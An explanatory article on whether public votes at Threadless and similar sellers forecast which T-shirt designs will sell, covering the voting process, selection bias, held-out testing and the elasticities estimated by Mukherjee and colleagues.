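# Do crowd votes predict which creative designs will sell?

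## How a public vote comes to choose designs for sale

In a crowd vote, a seller asks many members of the public to rate or choose among designs that are not yet on sale. Sellers of T-shirts, stationery, clothing and toys have used such votes to decide what to make, and some treat the result as a forecast of sales. The best-documented case is Threadless, a Chicago T-shirt company founded in 2000. Two research teams have analysed its records, and one had each shirt's revenue as well as its votes.

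Crowd voting is a part of crowdsourcing, in which a firm uses an open call to give a large, undefined group of people work that its own staff would otherwise do. Mukherjee, Xiao and colleagues write in *Does the Opinion of the Crowd Predict Commercial Success?* that the journalist Jeff Howe coined the word "crowdsourcing" in 2006 to describe what Threadless was doing. At Threadless the public both drew and judged the designs, but a seller can also ask the public to judge designs that its own staff drew.

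### The seller's problem

A new design has no sales record, and the seller usually has to pay for stock before the first customer sees it. New products often fail at rates of 50 percent or more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing the Risks of New Product Development*, and many of the failed products work well but have no market.

Threadless received about 150,000 designs between January 2004 and July 2010. Mukherjee and colleagues report revenues for the 1,790 that it turned into shirts, a little over one in a hundred. During a typical week, members scored about 450 designs a day. T-shirts cost roughly the same to make whatever picture is on them, so profit depended heavily on picking the right pictures. Even among the designs that reached the shop, revenue over the first three months varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 72 percent of the mean.

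### How Threadless ran the vote, 2004 to 2010

Anyone could register for free and submit a design at any time by uploading an image and giving it a title. Staff then checked the submission before opening it to votes. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) lists the usual grounds for refusal, including copyrighted material, copies of earlier work, poor image files and designs with too many colours to print. Jeffrey Kalmikoff, then the company's chief creative officer, admitted that staff also occasionally removed ugly designs to spare the voters, according to a 2007 column by the journalist Rob Walker quoted in Portigal's blog post *Dynamic Crowd Wisdom*.

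Voting on each design ran for seven days. Registered members scored it in whole numbers from 0 ("I don't like this design") to 5 ("I love this design"). The site showed open designs in random order so that early entries did not collect more votes just by appearing at the top of the page. It also hid the running score because Threadless wanted each member's own opinion. People who can see how others have voted tend to move towards the apparent consensus, which researchers call herding or the bandwagon effect. After voting closed, the company published the average score and the number of votes, but never how individual members had voted.

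These safeguards had gaps. Members who browsed the site saw designs in random order, but designers also brought in their own voters. *The Customer is the Company*, Chafkin's 2008 profile for the business magazine *Inc.*, describes designers posting links on their blogs and MySpace pages and asking friends to click and vote, using web graphics that Threadless supplied for the purpose. Accounts differ on whether voters could also see comments. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a numerical vote with no text beside the image. Riedl and colleagues, who had ten years of data directly from the company, describe a page with a short description, a count of votes so far and a comment thread, which let members read other people's opinions, though not their scores, before voting.

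Mukherjee and colleagues write that designers could not rate their own work. But Riedl and colleagues found almost 115,000 such ratings in the company's records for 2001 to 2011, so it is unlikely that a ban held throughout that period.

Voters scored harshly, and fewer than one vote in five was positive. An average design drew 178 positive votes (4s and 5s), 339 neutral votes (2s and 3s) and 396 negative votes (0s and 1s). A design could therefore win with a middling score. Most winners in 2007 averaged 2.6 or more out of 5, according to the column that Portigal quotes.

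After the vote, staff chose which designs to print, without a fixed formula. They typically took three to six a week from among those with the highest averages, and the median printed design was in the 98th percentile of its week. But one batch in 2007 included a design with an average of 2.0. Positive votes separated the chosen designs from the rest more clearly than neutral or negative votes did. Jake Nickell, a co-founder, gave some of the reasons staff did not always follow the averages in an interview with Lindberg, in *Jake Nickell*. After Threadless printed a Star Wars design, members submitted many more, and a lot of them scored well, but staff held back because they did not want to become a Star Wars T-shirt company. Staff also looked for designs with many very high and many very low ratings, which Nickell believed sold well because people argued about them. Kalmikoff had made the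 same claim in 2007, but neither man gave figures to support it.

The winning designer received a cash prize, US$2,000 in 2010, and Threadless printed the shirt. *Crowd Control* (Walker, 2007) puts the batch size at 1,500 shirts. The company then sold the shirts to anyone, though only registered members could vote.

### From a forum thread to a marketplace

The process grew out of a hobby. In 2000 Nickell, then a 20-year-old part-time art student in Chicago, won a T-shirt contest on Dreamless, an online forum for designers and programmers. He told Gil (2012), in *Chicago Production*, that he started Threadless an hour later with a forum post inviting designs and promising to print the best ones. He and Jacob DeHart, a friend from the forum, put in $1,000 between them. Their first contest, in November 2000, drew just under 100 entries, and the winners received two free shirts each. The founders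 printed 24 copies of each of five designs, which sold out quickly at $12 a shirt. They added the scoring system in the following months. By 2006 annual sales had reached $18 million.

Chafkin's profile reported that Threadless had "never produced a flop", since every shirt eventually sold out. This is weaker evidence for the vote than it sounds, because selling out a fixed batch shows only that demand was at least as large as the batch. It doesn't show how many more shirts would have sold, or how long the stock would have lasted without devoted members and plenty of press attention.

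Threadless still holds votes. According to its help page *How do I submit a design to a Design Challenge?*, designers submit an image, a title and a description, and most entries are open for scoring for seven days. Staff then weigh each design's concept, execution, score and commercial viability, so they can reject a design with a high score or print one with a low score. In *How are the submissions chosen?*, Threadless confirms that staff make the final decision and counts anything close to 3 or above as a very high score. Another help page still gives a voting period of ten days, which conflicts with the company's instructions to designers. The same page correctly gives the scale as 1 to 5, since Threadless dropped the zero after February 2011.

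A larger change is that artists can now sell a design before Threadless staff have judged it. Most entries can go on sale immediately in an Artist Shop, an online store that the artist runs on Threadless's platform. Staff consider sales in that shop, among other things, when they choose designs for the Marketplace, the company's main store. Some designs therefore reach staff with a sales history, which the designs of 2004 to 2010 did not have, and the vote is no longer the only signal from the public.

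Threadless has also changed how it pays artists. In Chafkin's account, the prize for a winning design rose from $100 in the early years to $2,500 by 2008, though other sources give $2,000 for 2007 and 2010. By 2012 Nickell described the prize as $2,000 plus royalties. Since early 2025 the artist has earned 10 percent of the net retail price of each Marketplace sale, according to Threadless' *How do Artist Earnings work?*; the other 90 percent is the "base fee" in Threadless' *Policy Concerning Payments to Artists and Artist Shop Owners*. In an Artist Shop, the artist keeps what remains of the net price after a fee for production and processing. Threadless says it still awards cash prizes in some themed challenges. Unlike a royalty, the old lump sum rewarded a designer for being chosen, however well the shirt sold.

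### Other sellers that use votes

Other companies give the vote more or less power than Threadless did. Minted, which sells stationery and art, shows voters one entry at a time without the artist's name. According to Minted's *How does voting work*, votes alone decide the top-ranked winners, and its editors add further picks. Lego considers making a product that a fan proposes on Lego Ideas only if the proposal gains 10,000 supporters. ModCloth, an online retailer of vintage-style clothing, has used votes on product concepts to help choose its range.

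### Votes, reviews and crowdfunding

Crowd votes and product reviews both often come as a number on a short scale, but reviewers have normally bought or used the product, while voters have seen only a picture of something that does not exist yet. Reviewers write publicly, mainly for other shoppers, whenever they like and in whatever form the site allows. Voters answer one set question for the seller within a fixed period, and the seller may never publish the individual votes.

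Another difference between votes and reviews is that scores at Threadless are mostly low, while online reviews in studies cited by Mukherjee and colleagues average above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A likely reason is that reviewers chose the product, while voters score whatever the site shows them. Findings about reviews and sales may therefore not hold for votes.

In crowdfunding, members of the public pay towards a project before it exists, and the project goes ahead if enough of them do, so the website hosting the campaign does not have to choose among the proposals. A pledge is already a kind of purchase, whereas a vote is only an opinion about one. Voting takes a little time but no money, and the seller still makes the decision and bears the risk of unsold stock.

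### Liking and buying

Psychologists call such an opinion an attitude, and they have studied for more than half a century how well attitudes predict what people do. In the research that Mukherjee and colleagues review, some studies of early product screening found that people forecast their own behaviour badly and later acted against their stated preferences. Other work found close agreement between preferences and behaviour when the question was specific enough. "Do you like this design?" is not very specific, because it leaves out the price, the colour of the shirt and whether the voter already owns many others.

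People also vote for reasons that have little to do with shopping. Frank Piller, a management professor who studied Threadless, told Chafkin that members took part to explore new designs and because it was fun, and many had scored thousands of designs. Some may have voted as they expected others to vote, and some were competing for the same prize. However, Mukherjee and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Piller and Susumu Ogawa, argue that people who vote for a design feel some obligation to buy it, so voting helps bring about the sale.

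Even if every voter did as promised, most sales would still be to other people. Mukherjee and colleagues split each shirt's revenue over its first three months among voters (members who had voted on that design), non-voters (members who had not) and outsiders (non-members). Voters accounted for about 2 percent, non-voters 40 percent and outsiders 57 percent.

A survey that Piller carried out for a 2006 paper seems to conflict with the sales records, since only 5 percent of the Threadless customers surveyed bought shirts without first voting on designs. But a customer who has voted on hundreds of designs may still buy one they never scored, and a survey can easily over-represent the keenest customers. The sales records are better evidence of who buys a given shirt. A seller who relies on votes therefore has to infer what people will pay for from what they say they like, and the preferences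 of the much larger number who never scored a design from those of the few hundred who did.

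## How to test whether votes forecast sales

A seller may want to estimate how many units each design will sell, to decide how many to print, or to rank the designs from best to worst, or just to pick a few to make. Votes can work well for one of these purposes and poorly for another. When UTS (2017), the Sydney university where one of the Threadless researchers works, announced the team's findings, it said crowdsourcing can "accurately predict" which products will succeed before anyone pays to make them, but that claim means little unless we know which purpose was tested.

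### Ten invented designs

In an example with invented figures, a seller runs two separate votes on the same ten designs, then prints all ten and counts how many of each sell.

| Design | Shirts sold | Place in vote X | Place in vote Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1,200 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 900 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 700 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 600 | 5 | 8 |
| F | 500 | 6 | 3 |
| G | 400 | 7 | 10 |
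| H | 300 | 8 | 2 |
| I | 250 | 9 | 6 |
| J | 150 | 10 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure of ranking, compares two orderings of the same items. It equals 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and is near 0 when they are unrelated. If n is the number of designs and D is the sum of the squared differences between each design's place in the vote and its place in sales, the correlation is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n). Vote X has only four designs out of place, giving a D of 12 and a correlation of 0.93. Vote Y's order is almost unrelated to sales, with a D of 162 and a correlation of 0.02.

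Suppose the seller can afford to print only three designs. One way to score the choice is to count hits among the top k, meaning how many of the k chosen designs are among the k best sellers. With k = 3, vote X scores two hits (B and C) and vote Y scores one (A). Another way is to divide the revenue from the chosen designs by the revenue from the best possible choice. If every shirt has the same price, the best choice is A, B and C, with 6,100 sales. A seller who follows vote X prints B, C and D, which sell 2,800 shirts, or 46 percent of the best possible revenue. One who follows vote Y prints A, H and F, which sell 4,800, or 79 percent.

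So the vote with the nearly perfect ranking earns much less, because it puts the one big seller, A, in fourth place. It barely beats picking three designs at random, which would sell 2,700 shirts on average because A would be among them 30 percent of the time. Vote Y may also have been lucky, since a vote with no information would put A in its top three just as often. Comparing two votes on money earned takes many rounds of choices, because a single big seller can decide any one round.

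Neither vote estimates how many shirts a design will sell, because each only ranks the designs. A forecaster who predicted 900 sales for every design would get the total exactly right but have no basis for choosing between them. A forecaster who predicted double the true figure each time would rank the designs perfectly but leave the seller with far too much stock. The test for estimates is the size of their errors, usually in percentage terms.

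### Why the best few matter most

Sales in the invented example are more unequal than those at Threadless. The average is 64 percent above the median in the example, but average revenue per printed shirt at Threadless was only 16 percent above the median in the figures that Mukherjee and colleagues report. The more unequal the sales, the more a seller should care about finding the best few designs, and the less about ranking the middle ones correctly.

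*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) argues that a firm looking for its next product should prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones, because it will develop only a few of them. A manufacturer, by contrast, would rather make 100 good units than one superb unit and 99 that have to be scrapped.

Girotra and his co-authors model ideas as random draws from a distribution of quality. The best draw tends to be better when there are more ideas, when the average idea is better, and usually when ideas vary more. One distribution they consider is the Gumbel, a bell curve with a longer upper tail. Under it, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is σ × ln(n) above the average, where σ measures the spread, so going from 12 ideas to 28 helps as much as going from 120 to 280. The model assumes that the firm can recognise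 its best idea, which they treat as a separate ability.

They tested that ability with 44 students, who invented products for sports shops and student rooms in groups of four. Each student took part in two sessions, one in which the group worked together for 30 minutes and one in which its members spent the first ten minutes alone. Groups that began alone produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout. Another 88 students then rated how likely they were to buy each product on a ten-point scale, a measure called purchase intent.

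The groups also chose their own five best ideas, and most of the advantage disappeared at that step. Among groups that began alone, the five ideas with the best ratings averaged 6.20 for purchase intent. The five that the groups chose averaged 4.95, almost the same as the 4.93 for all their ideas. The rank correlation between the groups' orderings and the raters' was under 0.2 in every comparison. The 6.20 is somewhat inflated, because some of the top scores among many noisy ratings are high by chance. The ratings also don't measure actual sales. The groups were judging their own ideas, by consensus, in five minutes, so several hundred strangers scoring someone else's T-shirt might well do better.

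### How much a noisy signal is worth

A seller who has many designs but makes very few of them can profit from a fairly weak signal. The gain depends on how closely the signal tracks sales, what share of the designs the seller makes, and how much sales vary between designs.

It is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of sales, because sales differ by multiples: on a log scale, going from 100 shirts to 200 is the same step as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Call the average log sales of all the designs m and their standard deviation σ. Measure each design's vote, s, in standard deviations above or below the average vote, and call the correlation between votes and log sales r. If votes and log sales follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), designs with a vote of s have average log sales of

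m + r × σ × s.

A seller who makes only the designs with the highest votes raises the average s from zero to some higher value, i, called the selection intensity. The average log sales of the chosen designs therefore exceed those of the whole pool by

gain = r × i × σ.

Animal breeders use the same formula to work out how much milk yield will rise if they breed only from the best cows. The intensity, i, depends only on p, the fraction of designs that clear the cut-off. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by p.

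Threadless printed 1,790 of 150,030 designs, or about 1.2 percent. The cut-off for the top 1.2 percent of a normal distribution is 2.26 standard deviations above the average. Dividing the height of the normal curve at that point, 0.031, by the fraction printed gives a selection intensity of about 2.6. Suppose the standard deviation of log sales is 0.65, which is roughly what a standard deviation of sales equal to 72 percent of the mean implies if log sales are normal. If votes and log sales have a correlation of 0.3, the gain in log sales is 0.3 × 2.6 × 0.65, or about 0.51. The typical chosen design then sells e^0.51, or about 1.7, times as much as the typical design in the pool. With a correlation of 0.6, the multiple is about 2.8.

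| Correlation between votes and log sales, all designs | Share of variation in log sales explained | Typical pick's sales as a multiple of the pool's | Correlation the seller would see among the picks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5.4 | 1.00 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a design's vote barely helps a seller estimate how many shirts to print, because it shrinks the spread of forecast errors only from 0.65 to 0.62. Yet using the same vote to choose about one design in a hundred raises typical sales by two thirds. Much of the disagreement over whether votes "work" may come from some people thinking of estimating sales and others of choosing designs.

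A seller can also use the formula to decide where to spend effort. At a correlation of 0.3, choosing one design in 1,000 instead of one in 100 requires ten times as many submissions but raises the multiple only from 1.7 to 1.9. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 2.8.

The correlations in the table are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true one for all the designs submitted to Threadless. The spread of 0.65 is also an assumption. It may be too low, because Mukherjee and colleagues' model puts the spread of log revenue at 0.65 after accounting for votes and season, which suggests that the total spread is wider. The intensity of 2.6 is too high for the votes alone, since staff did not simply print the top scorers. The assumption of a normal curve matters most at the top of the range, where the seller is choosing. If voters can tell bad designs from good ones but not good from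 excellent, the real gain will be smaller than the formula gives.

### The designs nobody made

The formula needs the correlation between votes and sales across all the designs, which a seller can't observe. Threadless had votes on every design but sales only for the ones it printed, so it couldn't check whether the other 148,240 would have sold. This is the selection problem. The printed designs are also unusual because most were chosen partly for their high votes.

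A correlation measured within such a narrow group usually looks weaker than it is, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of a researcher who studies age and athletic performance using only college students. They are all about the same age, so age seems to make hardly any difference, although toddlers and 80-year-olds both run more slowly than 20-year-olds.

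The last column of the table shows the correlation a seller would measure after printing exactly the top 1.2 percent of designs by votes. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23 among the printed designs, and one of 0.3 would appear as 0.10. A company with 50 products on sale could not tell 0.10 from zero, because chance alone would move the figure by about 0.14 either way. It might drop the vote as worthless even though the vote was raising typical sales by two thirds.

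Selection can reverse a correlation as well as weaken it. In a simulation by Small, students' performance depended equally on two traits, such as a test score and research experience, and graduate schools admitted the 23 percent who looked strongest. Each trait explained a quarter of the variation in performance across all the students, but the correlations among those admitted were misleadingly low, and badly weighted admission rules could even make them negative. This happened because students with poor test scores got in only if they had a lot of research experience. Something similar could happen at Threadless, where a design with mediocre votes reached the shop only if staff saw something else in it. If staff were often right, those designs would sell well, and votes would look unrelated to sales or even negatively related to them.

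The bias can also make votes look more predictive than they are. If a seller prints more copies of the top-scoring designs, or gives them the best spot on the website, those designs will sell more for that reason alone.

Statisticians have formulas for correcting a correlation for range restriction, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about cases that nobody observed. In one report on the GRE, the American admission test for graduate schools, corrections raised one correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 and another from 0.25 to 0.50. *Predictive validities* (2009) argues that corrected figures overstate how useful a test is for actual decisions, since a test that does badly among the students studied will probably do badly among applicants too. This objection is weaker for crowd votes, because a seller uses them on the whole pool of designs, good and bad. But corrections can also be too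 large. According to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, from the American personnel research organisation HumRRO, the psychologist Paul Sackett re-examined decades of research on hiring tests and found that his field had systematically overcorrected for range restriction. With better corrections, structured interviews may overtake tests of mental ability as the best predictor of job performance. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with selection by modelling the staff's choice of designs to print together with each shirt's revenue, which also relies on assumptions about the unprinted designs.

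The cleaner solution is to release some designs regardless of their votes. The US Army Air Forces did the equivalent with pilots in the Second World War. Its psychologists, led by John Flanagan, had built aptitude tests to decide who should train. To check the tests, the service sent 1,143 men to pilot training whatever their scores, including the 42 percent whom the normal rules would have turned away (Cucina and Bowling, 2016, *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology*). Among all these men, those with higher scores were more likely to finish the course.

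A seller could do the same by drawing some designs at random from each year's submissions. About 85 designs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. In the Threadless example, a random design would typically sell about 60 percent as much as one chosen by votes, so the test has a real cost, though short runs or printing to order would limit it. Deliberately releasing some low scorers gives more information per shirt because it widens the range of votes. The seller then has to weight each design by how common its score is among all submissions, or the extremes will exaggerate the correlation. With either method, the extra designs need the same price and publicity as the rest.

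Threadless's Artist Shops now provide some of this evidence, because artists can sell designs there that staff never chose. However, a shop's sales depend heavily on how much the artist promotes it.

### Testing the forecast on new designs

Studies of votes and sales usually fit a regression, an equation that relates sales to votes, and report whether each coefficient is statistically significant. A significant coefficient means that a link as strong as the one in the data would rarely turn up by chance if there were no real link. Significance doesn't measure the size of the forecast errors. With 1,790 designs, a correlation of 0.1 gives a t-statistic of about 4.2, more than double the usual threshold of 2, though the votes explain only 1 percent of the variation in sales.

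The other weakness of a fitted equation is that it nearly always performs better on the designs used to fit it than it will on the next batch. Fitting adjusts the coefficients to suit those designs, including any patterns that arose by chance. A held-out test avoids this problem by checking the forecast on designs that were not used to build the equation.

*Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* shows how much difference it can make to test a model on data that was not used to build it. The paper covers 4,191 expert-judged product ideas from 21 contests on a commercial platform. Earlier researchers had published three models for recognising good ideas from their wording or their proposers' contacts, but had tested each model on the same data they used to build it. On ideas held out from the fitting, even the best of the three could not match the experts' choice of the best ideas.

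A simpler model did better at the more modest task of discarding bad ideas. It could discard 44 percent of the ideas while losing only 14 percent of the good ones, whereas discarding the same number at random would have lost 44 percent. This comparison is a useful way to score a vote that the seller uses only to shorten a list for staff to judge. But the tests used the experts' opinion to decide which ideas were good, so they don't show which ideas would have sold.

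Mukherjee and colleagues chose an explanatory model because they wanted coefficients with a clear economic meaning that other researchers could compare across settings. They argued that machine-learning methods, though good at prediction, do not provide these. They report no held-out test. Their model also gives votes a different weight each year, which makes sense for describing the past but is awkward for forecasting. A seller choosing designs in January 2010 could not have known the weights for 2010, because estimating them requires sales data from that year.

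To run a held-out test, the seller sorts past designs by release date, fits the forecasting rule on the earlier ones, and then applies it unchanged to the later ones. The seller scores the forecasts on the measure that matters for their purpose, such as the size of the errors, the rank correlation or the share of the best possible revenue. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random because designs released in the same month share a season and a fashion, so a random split would fit the rule partly on the same conditions it is tested on. The seller also should not try twenty rules on the later designs and report the best, because those designs would then have helped to choose the rule. Even a well-run test covers only designs that went on sale, so it does not remove the selection problem.

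### A checklist for claims that votes predict sales

The notes on Threadless refer to the study behind the UTS announcement.

1. **Which job did the researchers test?** The UTS wording suggests picking winners, but the study estimated how revenue changes with the number of votes of each kind.
2. **What counted as success, and over what period?** At Threadless it was revenue in the first three months, with a separate analysis of months 4 to 24.
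3. **Did voting end before sales began?** At Threadless it did.
4. **Are there sales for designs that scored badly?** Threadless printed few of them and chose none at random.
5. **Did high scorers get more stock, a better price or more publicity?** If so, some of the link between votes and sales may be the seller's own doing.
6. **Did anyone fix the forecasting rule in advance and try it on later designs?** The Threadless researchers did not report such a test.
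7. **How much better was the vote than another way of choosing?** Useful comparisons are random picks, the staff's own choices without the votes, and whatever the seller did before.

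## What the votes on Threadless predicted

In the data Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, shirts with more positive votes earned more, and shirts with more neutral votes earned less, whether the buyers were members or not. Negative votes had no consistent link with revenue.

### The data

The records hold 146,118,048 votes from 635,401 members on 150,093 designs. After dropping 62 designs with no named designer and one with no submission date, the researchers had 150,030 designs by 48,556 people. Staff turned 1,790 of these into shirts, and those designs earned an average of $19,188 each in their first three months.

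Voters could not see running scores during the study. On 20 January 2011, almost six months after the study's last votes, Threadless began showing members a design's current average just after they had scored it (Tanaka, Ran and colleagues, 2017, *Follow the Crowds?*).

The researchers reduced each design's votes to three counts (positive, neutral and negative) instead of using its average score. Going from 4 to 5 on the 0 to 5 scale could mean more than going from 2 to 3, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others favour them. The researchers also suspected that designers were giving rivals zeros, which would distort an average. They did not check whether the three counts forecast revenue better than the average score.

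The study seems never to have appeared in full in a journal. A University of Melbourne staff page lists a 2018 version by Ping Xiao, one of the lead authors, but its identifier belongs to an abstract in conference proceedings. Xiao's own list, *Papers*, which runs to 2024, has no journal version. The full text is a working paper with several misprints that affect how to read its results.

### From vote counts to revenue

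The main equation relates the logarithm of a shirt's revenue to the logarithms of its three vote counts:

log(revenue) = a + b₁ × log(positive) + b₂ × log(neutral) + b₃ × log(negative) + adjustments + error.

Because both sides of the equation are in logarithms, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are elasticities. If b₁ is 1.28, a shirt with 10 percent more positive votes than another, and the same number of neutral and negative votes, should earn about 13 percent more, since 1.1 to the power 1.28 is about 1.13.

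The adjustments remove influences that have nothing to do with a particular design. One set covers each quarter separately to remove the effects of the seasons and the company's growth, so the equation in effect compares shirts released in the same three months. Two other terms measure competition by counting the designs open for voting and the new shirts put on sale in the four weeks before a shirt's release. Neither had a detectable link with revenue. The authors think this is because the designs differed so much, and buyers liked variety so much, that one shirt rarely took sales from another.

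The researchers estimated a separate b₁, b₂ and b₃ for each year. They fitted the equation to total revenue, and separately to revenue from voters, from non-voters and from outsiders.

The elasticities do not account for who drew the design. Staff choosing designs cannot know in advance how much extra a particular designer will sell, and most designers with a printed shirt had only one, so there was nothing to compare it with. If a popular designer attracts both friendly votes and loyal buyers, the elasticities include the effect of that popularity. This does little harm to a forecast, because the popularity will help sales too. But a designer who persuades 50 more friends to vote should not expect the extra sales that the elasticity implies.

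### Allowing for what staff saw in a design

Staff printed some designs with middling votes for other qualities they saw in them, and this selection could hide the value of votes among the printed shirts. To correct for it, the researchers added a second equation for the staff's choice. It gives each of the 150,030 designs a selection score based on its three vote counts, the competition it faced during voting and the quarter in which its designer submitted it. In the model, staff print a design if its score plus an error is above zero. The error covers everything not reflected in the votes that attracted or put off staff. The revenue equation has its own error, which is large when a shirt sells better than its votes implied. If staff can spot designs that will sell better than their votes imply, designs with a large error in one equation will tend to have a large error in the other.

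The usual method, named after the economist James Heckman, assumes that the two errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve, which fixes the shape of the link between them. Mukherjee and colleagues instead used copulas, which are formulas that join two separate distributions into one without changing either. A copula describes how a design's rank on one error relates to its rank on the other. Some copulas allow the link to be stronger among the highest ranks than among the lowest, or the reverse.

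The team tried nine copulas, including one with no link between staff errors and sales errors, and kept the Plackett copula because it fitted best. Its single parameter, θ, measures the link between the two errors. Designs are ranked by each error, and each ranking can be split in two at any point. The odds that a design is in the upper sales group are always θ times as high for designs in the upper staff group as for designs in the lower staff group. If θ is 1, there is no link. If θ were 4 and both rankings were split in the middle, two thirds of the designs that staff liked more than the votes suggested would also sell better than the votes suggested.

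The data clearly showed a link, both for total revenue and for each group of buyers. But the results tables do not give θ, so readers cannot tell whether the designs that staff favoured against the votes sold better or worse than expected.

The correction also needs something that affects whether staff print a design but not how well the shirt sells. The researchers used the quarter in which the design was submitted. Designers submit more in some seasons, which can change a design's chance of selection. Demand for T-shirts is also seasonal, but a shirt's sales depend on the quarter of its release, which comes later because manufacturing takes time. This reasoning would fail if some seasons brought in better designs in ways that voters missed, for example if design students submitted their coursework every summer. Nobody can check that, because it concerns designs that never went on sale.

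### The results by group of buyers

The table gives the average of the seven yearly elasticities for revenue in the first three months. The last column comes from the equation for total revenue.

| | Voters | Non-voters | Outsiders | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive votes | 1.74 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Neutral votes | −1.42 | −0.95 | −0.80 | −0.87 |
| Negative votes | 0.57 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
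| Sum of the three | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average revenue per shirt | $417 | $7,748 | $11,023 | $19,188 |

The paper's text misprints the outsiders' figure for negative votes as 0.57, the same as the voters' figure. In the paper's table of yearly estimates, the outsiders' figure is positive only in 2004 and averages −0.29.

Positive votes went with higher revenue in every year and from every group. The results for non-voters and outsiders matter most to a seller, because those groups brought in 98 percent of the revenue without having scored the design. Positive votes predicted both groups' purchases almost equally well, even though the researchers found that voters bought a noticeably different selection of shirts, while non-voters and outsiders bought broadly similar ones.

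Neutral votes were associated with lower revenue, again in every year and from every group. The paper cites researchers on the craft beer industry, who argued that when a market offers many distinct products, people buy only what they love. Threadless customers could choose among hundreds of shirts, so a shirt they found merely all right had little chance of selling.

Ranking designs by average score can reward them for neutral votes, even though more neutral votes are associated with lower revenue. For a design with the average 178 positive, 339 neutral and 396 negative votes, ten more positive votes are associated with about 7 percent more revenue, ten more neutral votes with about 2.5 percent less, and ten more negative votes with only about half a percent less. That design would have an average score of about 2, so a neutral vote of 3 would raise its average and a negative vote of 0 would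 lower it. However, neutral and negative counts rose and fell together much more closely than either did with positive votes, so the estimates of their separate effects are less certain than the estimate for positive votes.

For total revenue, the three elasticities add up to 0.21, so a shirt with twice as many votes of every kind would earn about 16 percent more. When UTS announced the study, it said that greater engagement also predicted better sales, and this small effect is the closest result in the paper's tables. The share of votes that were 4s and 5s mattered much more.

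Negative votes were the least reliable of the three. In the equation for total revenue, they had a statistically significant link with lower revenue in 2005 and 2006, and none in the other five years.

### Did staff already weigh the votes correctly?

In the equation for the staff's choice, the weights on the three vote counts average 2.41 for positive, −1.62 for neutral and −0.34 for negative over the seven years. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions can be compared with those for revenue. When the weight on positive votes is scaled to 1, the weights on neutral and negative votes are −0.67 and −0.14 for the staff's choice and −0.68 and −0.16 for revenue.

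On these figures, which the authors do not calculate, staff without any formula gave the votes almost exactly the weights that would have worked best. This suggests that staff did not simply follow the average score but passed over designs that many people found just all right, which fits Jake Nickell's remark, quoted earlier, that staff looked for designs with both very high and very low ratings.

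Some evidence goes against this conclusion. In *Threads of Success*, a seminar on what seems to be an earlier version of the study, Mukherjee (2016) reported a "substantive difference" between the company's selection criteria and the factors associated with commercial success. The seminar's abstract gives no figures and may refer to factors other than votes, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The match could also be partly an artefact. The correction for selection uses the staff's selection score, so a slight error in the correction would add some multiple of the staff's weights to the revenue equation, making the staff's weights and the revenue weights look more alike than they are.

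### What the elasticities mean for two designs

Suppose that members gave each of two designs, a fox and a kite, 900 votes.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 250 | 350 | 300 |
| Kite | 180 | 350 | 370 |

The neutral counts are equal, so they cancel out. The fox has 1.39 times as many positive votes, and 1.39 to the power 1.28 is 1.52. It has 0.81 times as many negative votes, and 0.81 to the power −0.20 is 1.04. The product of 1.52 and 1.04 is about 1.6, so the fox should earn about 1.6 times as much as the kite. The multiple runs from about 1.4 in 2004 to 1.7 in 2008 if we use the weights for single years instead of the averages.

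But shirts with identical votes still sold very differently. The error in the equation for total revenue has a standard deviation of 0.65 on the log scale. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of shirts with a typical forecast of $16,000 would earn between about $8,000 and $31,000.

The same spread can be used to estimate how often the better-scoring design would sell more. The fox is expected to outsell the kite by 0.46 on the log scale. The difference between two shirts' errors has a standard deviation of 0.65 × √2, or 0.92, so the expected gap is about half a standard deviation. The fox would therefore outsell the kite about 7 times in 10, while a coin toss would pick the better seller 5 times in 10.

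This calculation is not in the paper. It ignores selection by treating the two designs as if they came from the whole pool of submissions, when staff had judged every shirt on sale to be worth printing. It also uses elasticities that the researchers fitted to these same shirts, so it probably makes the votes look slightly more predictive than they are. Even so, it is a useful check on the UTS announcement's advice that companies can safely put more resources into designs with higher ratings. A 60 percent advantage in expected revenue is worth a lot across a range of 100 shirts, but it doesn't make a large order of one design safe, because the fox would do worse than the kite 3 times in 10.

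The published results don't include an R², the share of the variation in revenue that an equation explains. The error has a standard deviation of 0.65, which is about the same as the total spread in log revenue if log revenue is normally distributed. So votes probably explain only a modest part of the differences among shirts the staff had already selected.

### Why negative votes went with higher sales to voters

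Among voters, the elasticity for negative votes was between 0.72 and 0.84 and statistically significant in each year from 2007 to 2010. Before 2007 it was not distinguishable from zero. From 2007 to 2010, voters seem to have bought more of a design when more of them disliked it. This affects about 2 percent of revenue, so it makes almost no difference to a sales forecast, but it matters when a seller decides whether to count low scores against a design, ignore them, or treat them as a sign that rivals feared it.

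The paper's preferred explanation is sabotage. Designers have a reason to give zeros to the strongest competing entries, so many zeros may indicate a good design. Riedl and colleagues found from individual votes that sabotage did occur at Threadless. The timing also fits, because the prize was about twenty times larger by 2007 than in the early years, which gave designers more reason to cheat.

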